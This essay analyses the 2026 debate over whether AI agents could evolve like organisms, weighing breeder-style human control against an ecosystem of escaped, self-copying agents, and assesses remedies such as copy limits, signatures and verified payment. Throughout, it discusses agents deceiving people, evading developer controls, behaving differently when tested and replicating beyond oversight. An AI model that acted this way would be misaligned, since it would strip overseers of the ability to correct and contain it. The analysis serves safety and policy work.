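In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people control selection and copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even in very simple systems. In Ray's Tierra, for example, short programs evolved to use other programs' copying code.

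In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral. The two sides therefore agree on the distinction, and both consider the ecosystem scenario dangerous. Stuff, a South African technology publication, reports that Müller and colleagues also accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely, though an agent could still escape.

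Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry and Friederich about what happens when designs spread between unrelated lines. Bacteria can acquire useful genes from one another instead of waiting for the right mutation. According to Stuff, Müller's group thinks a language model could similarly predict which functions it needs to survive, then find and add the code, which would speed up adaptation. Borrowing can make a trait spread faster while also reducing the advantage of the line that had it first.

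A more serious disagreement is whether breeding itself is safe. An announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, explains that animal breeders selected traits, such as faster growth, that didn't affect their control over the animals' reproduction. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could help an agent deceive people and escape control.

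The same mechanism ruined accuracy in the simulated arithmetic market, where selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. Suppose a developer scores many candidate agents on a capability test and keeps the better half. Let r be the correlation between capability and the ability to evade control. If both follow a bell curve among candidates and new versions inherit them fully, each round raises the average ability to evade control by about 0.8r standard deviations (a measure of the spread among candidates).

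The developer can prevent the increase by also selecting against evasion. If the developer can measure evasion accurately, keeping its average constant reduces the gain in capability per round to √(1 − r²) of what it would have been.

| Correlation between capability and evasion | Rise in evasion per round if ignored | Loss of capability gains if held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 2% |
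| 0.5 | 0.40 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 56% |

At a correlation of 0.2, a careful developer makes almost as much progress as a careless one. At 0.9, the careful developer makes less than half as much, and competition could well make such care hard to sustain. The danger in breeding for intelligence depends on this correlation, which someone could try to measure. In the nearest evidence, a simulated vending business, Li and colleagues found no sign that more capable agents misbehave more. However, the misbehavior there, such as sending a false email to a rival, takes less skill than evading a developer's controls.

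### The 2026 exchange

In a commentary in *PNAS*, which had published the paper by Müller and colleagues, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called their assessment of how close it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on 2 July that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers can't fully understand how the systems work and have to judge them by their behaviour. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

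If an agent passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at the usual 95% confidence level). At that rate, an agent that does a million jobs a day would fail about 300 of them. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real jobs, and an agent that behaves differently when tested could pass any number of them.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that judging by behaviour is risky but notes that breeders have nearly always worked that way. They bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is a good reply to the claim that breeders need to understand what they breed, but it doesn't answer the concern about rare failures. A dog that bites can hurt only the people near it, whereas a fault in a popular model is present in every copy.

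The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether evolved or trained, can give AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain further abilities, including copying themselves with variation. Boudry thinks language models show only the appearance of deception. A moth's misleading wing patterns spread through its lineage because they worked, but a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

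That may be true of a chatbot answering one user's question. It is less convincing for agents on a marketplace, where an owner runs more copies of whichever agent wins the most contracts. Ying and colleagues' bidding agents grew more deceptive as they learned to win contracts. If owners had copied the winners, deceptive instructions would have spread. This would have been poor selection by the owners rather than an escape from human control, because the owners would still have controlled the copying.

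Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want regulators to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. He cites opposition to nuclear energy, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and the suspension of a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused more often. But he grants that precaution is more reasonable when the possible damage is catastrophic and irreversible. The principle therefore gives little guidance about a particular rule until someone estimates the rule's downsides and how much danger it would remove.

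The remaining disagreement is about how near uncontrolled copying is and whether human selection will remain effective as agents become more capable. On the first question, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers, though they say evolution hasn't yet produced this ability. For an ecosystem to form, escaped copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences, pay for or steal computing power, and avoid removal for many generations. The two questions are separate, so someone who thinks escape is decades away could still worry that people will breed agents badly, and someone who trusts the breeders could still fear a single escape.

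### Control over copying

Both sides support at least one restriction. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and Müller and colleagues want rules that allow replication only under certain conditions. The HUN-REN Centre's announcement calls for centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", because partial control selects for agents that can evade it. Antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria in the same way.

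Imperfect control can still be useful. Suppose each escaped copy would make five others if nobody interfered, and controls stop 90% of them. Each copy makes 0.5 successors on average, so an average escape produces one new copy before the line dies out. If one new copy in 1,000 is a variant that evades the controls half the time, that variant makes 2.5 successors on average and can spread. The chance that one escape produces such a variant is about 0.1%. If controls stop only 81% of copies, an average escape produces 19 new copies, and the chance rises to about 2%.

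Tighter control leaves fewer opportunities for resistance to evolve. But even if each escape had only a 0.1% chance of producing a resistant variant, 1,000 separate escapes would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one, so preventing escapes matters as much as stopping escaped agents from spreading.

Control over copying would harm open-weight models most, because no one can take back weights that a developer has published. Complete control would effectively end open releases and remove some of the cheaper competitors that now limit what the leading developers can charge. It would also give great power to whoever approved the copying. A narrower ban on self-replicating agents would avoid most of these problems but would require a definition of self-replication. B's owner may already use a program that starts new copies of B when jobs pile up, and few people would want to ban that.

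### Measuring when an agent could evolve

Rana and Singh argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure where a system falls. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of five properties. Agent B could have all five and still be an ordinary business tool.

| Property | B under its owner's control | B with nobody in control |
|---|---|---|
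| Creates new copies | A program starts copies within a fixed budget | B rents servers and starts copies itself |
| Passes on changes | New copies load B's glossaries and notes | The same, but nobody can delete them |
| Produces variants | A model rewrites B's prompt and the owner approves it | B installs its own revisions |
| Faces selection | The owner keeps the most profitable version | Versions that can't pay for computing stop running |
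| Can act on the outside world | B uses a browser and one marketplace account | B opens accounts and moves money |

The thresholds that Rana and Singh suggest for release concern who is in charge, which makes them more useful than a checklist of whether each property is present. Such a checklist would give the same result for both columns. The thresholds include bans on autonomous acquisition of cloud computing and on unsupervised self-deployment, and requirements that agent variants be signed and revocable and that shutdown tests be specified in advance. They don't give numerical limits, such as how many copies a program may start before a person has to approve more.

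Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each line's prompts, memories, tools and model changes. Müller and colleagues similarly want developers to treat model variants as genetic material. These records could help with the problem in Ely and Szentes's model, since a bias too small to see in one version may become clear over a hundred versions. But records take work to keep, especially for an agent that revises its memory after every job, and they may contain customers' confidential documents. Small developers would find them harder to afford than large ones would. Dishonest developers could falsify them unless someone outside the company kept a separate log.

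### Payment for verified quality

Müller and colleagues also propose changing selection pressures so that deception is a disadvantage. The simplest way to do this in a market is to pay only for work that passes a check, much like the fines for wrong answers in the arithmetic market.

The method needs no control over copying, because agents that fail the checks can't earn enough to support more copies. But it selects only for what the checks measure. A buyer who verifies translations, for example, doesn't learn whether the translator also leaked the manuscript. Heavy pressure to pass a known test can also favour agents that pass it without doing good work, so buyers would have to vary their checks and keep some secret.

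Someone also has to pay for the checks. A buyer who gains only slightly from better checks has little reason to pay for them, even if they would protect everyone else. Marketplaces could spread the cost by charging a fee on every job, but a marketplace without the fee could offer lower prices. Legal liability would help, as it did in aviation, by making owners pay for harm to people who never bought anything from them. Courts would need to trace an agent to its owner to enforce it.

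### Limits on access to markets

An agent that spreads by earning money needs customers, a way to receive payment and a supplier of computing power. Regulators could require a human owner to approve each of these, which is one way to apply Rana and Singh's threshold against autonomous cloud acquisition. B could still win jobs on its own but couldn't use the income to start more copies of itself.

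If demand for translation doubles overnight, an agent that can rent more servers immediately will take jobs that B loses while waiting for its owner's approval. This gives each owner a reason to approve requests automatically, which is Hendrycks's second premise on a small scale. A spending cap would be more practical than approval for every server. With a cap of 50 copies a day, B could respond to ordinary changes in demand, and a person would still have to review any unusual increase.

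Limits also work only if most suppliers apply them. Hendrycks thinks unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection. But a single country willing to host unapproved agents could attract business from everywhere else. People could also rent computing power in their own names and hand it over to an agent.

Signatures would be easier to enforce at the point of sale. A marketplace could refuse any agent whose signature was missing or revoked, which would cut off an escaped copy's income without anyone needing to find the computer it was running on. This would not stop a copy that stole its computing power, so cloud providers would still have to detect intrusions.
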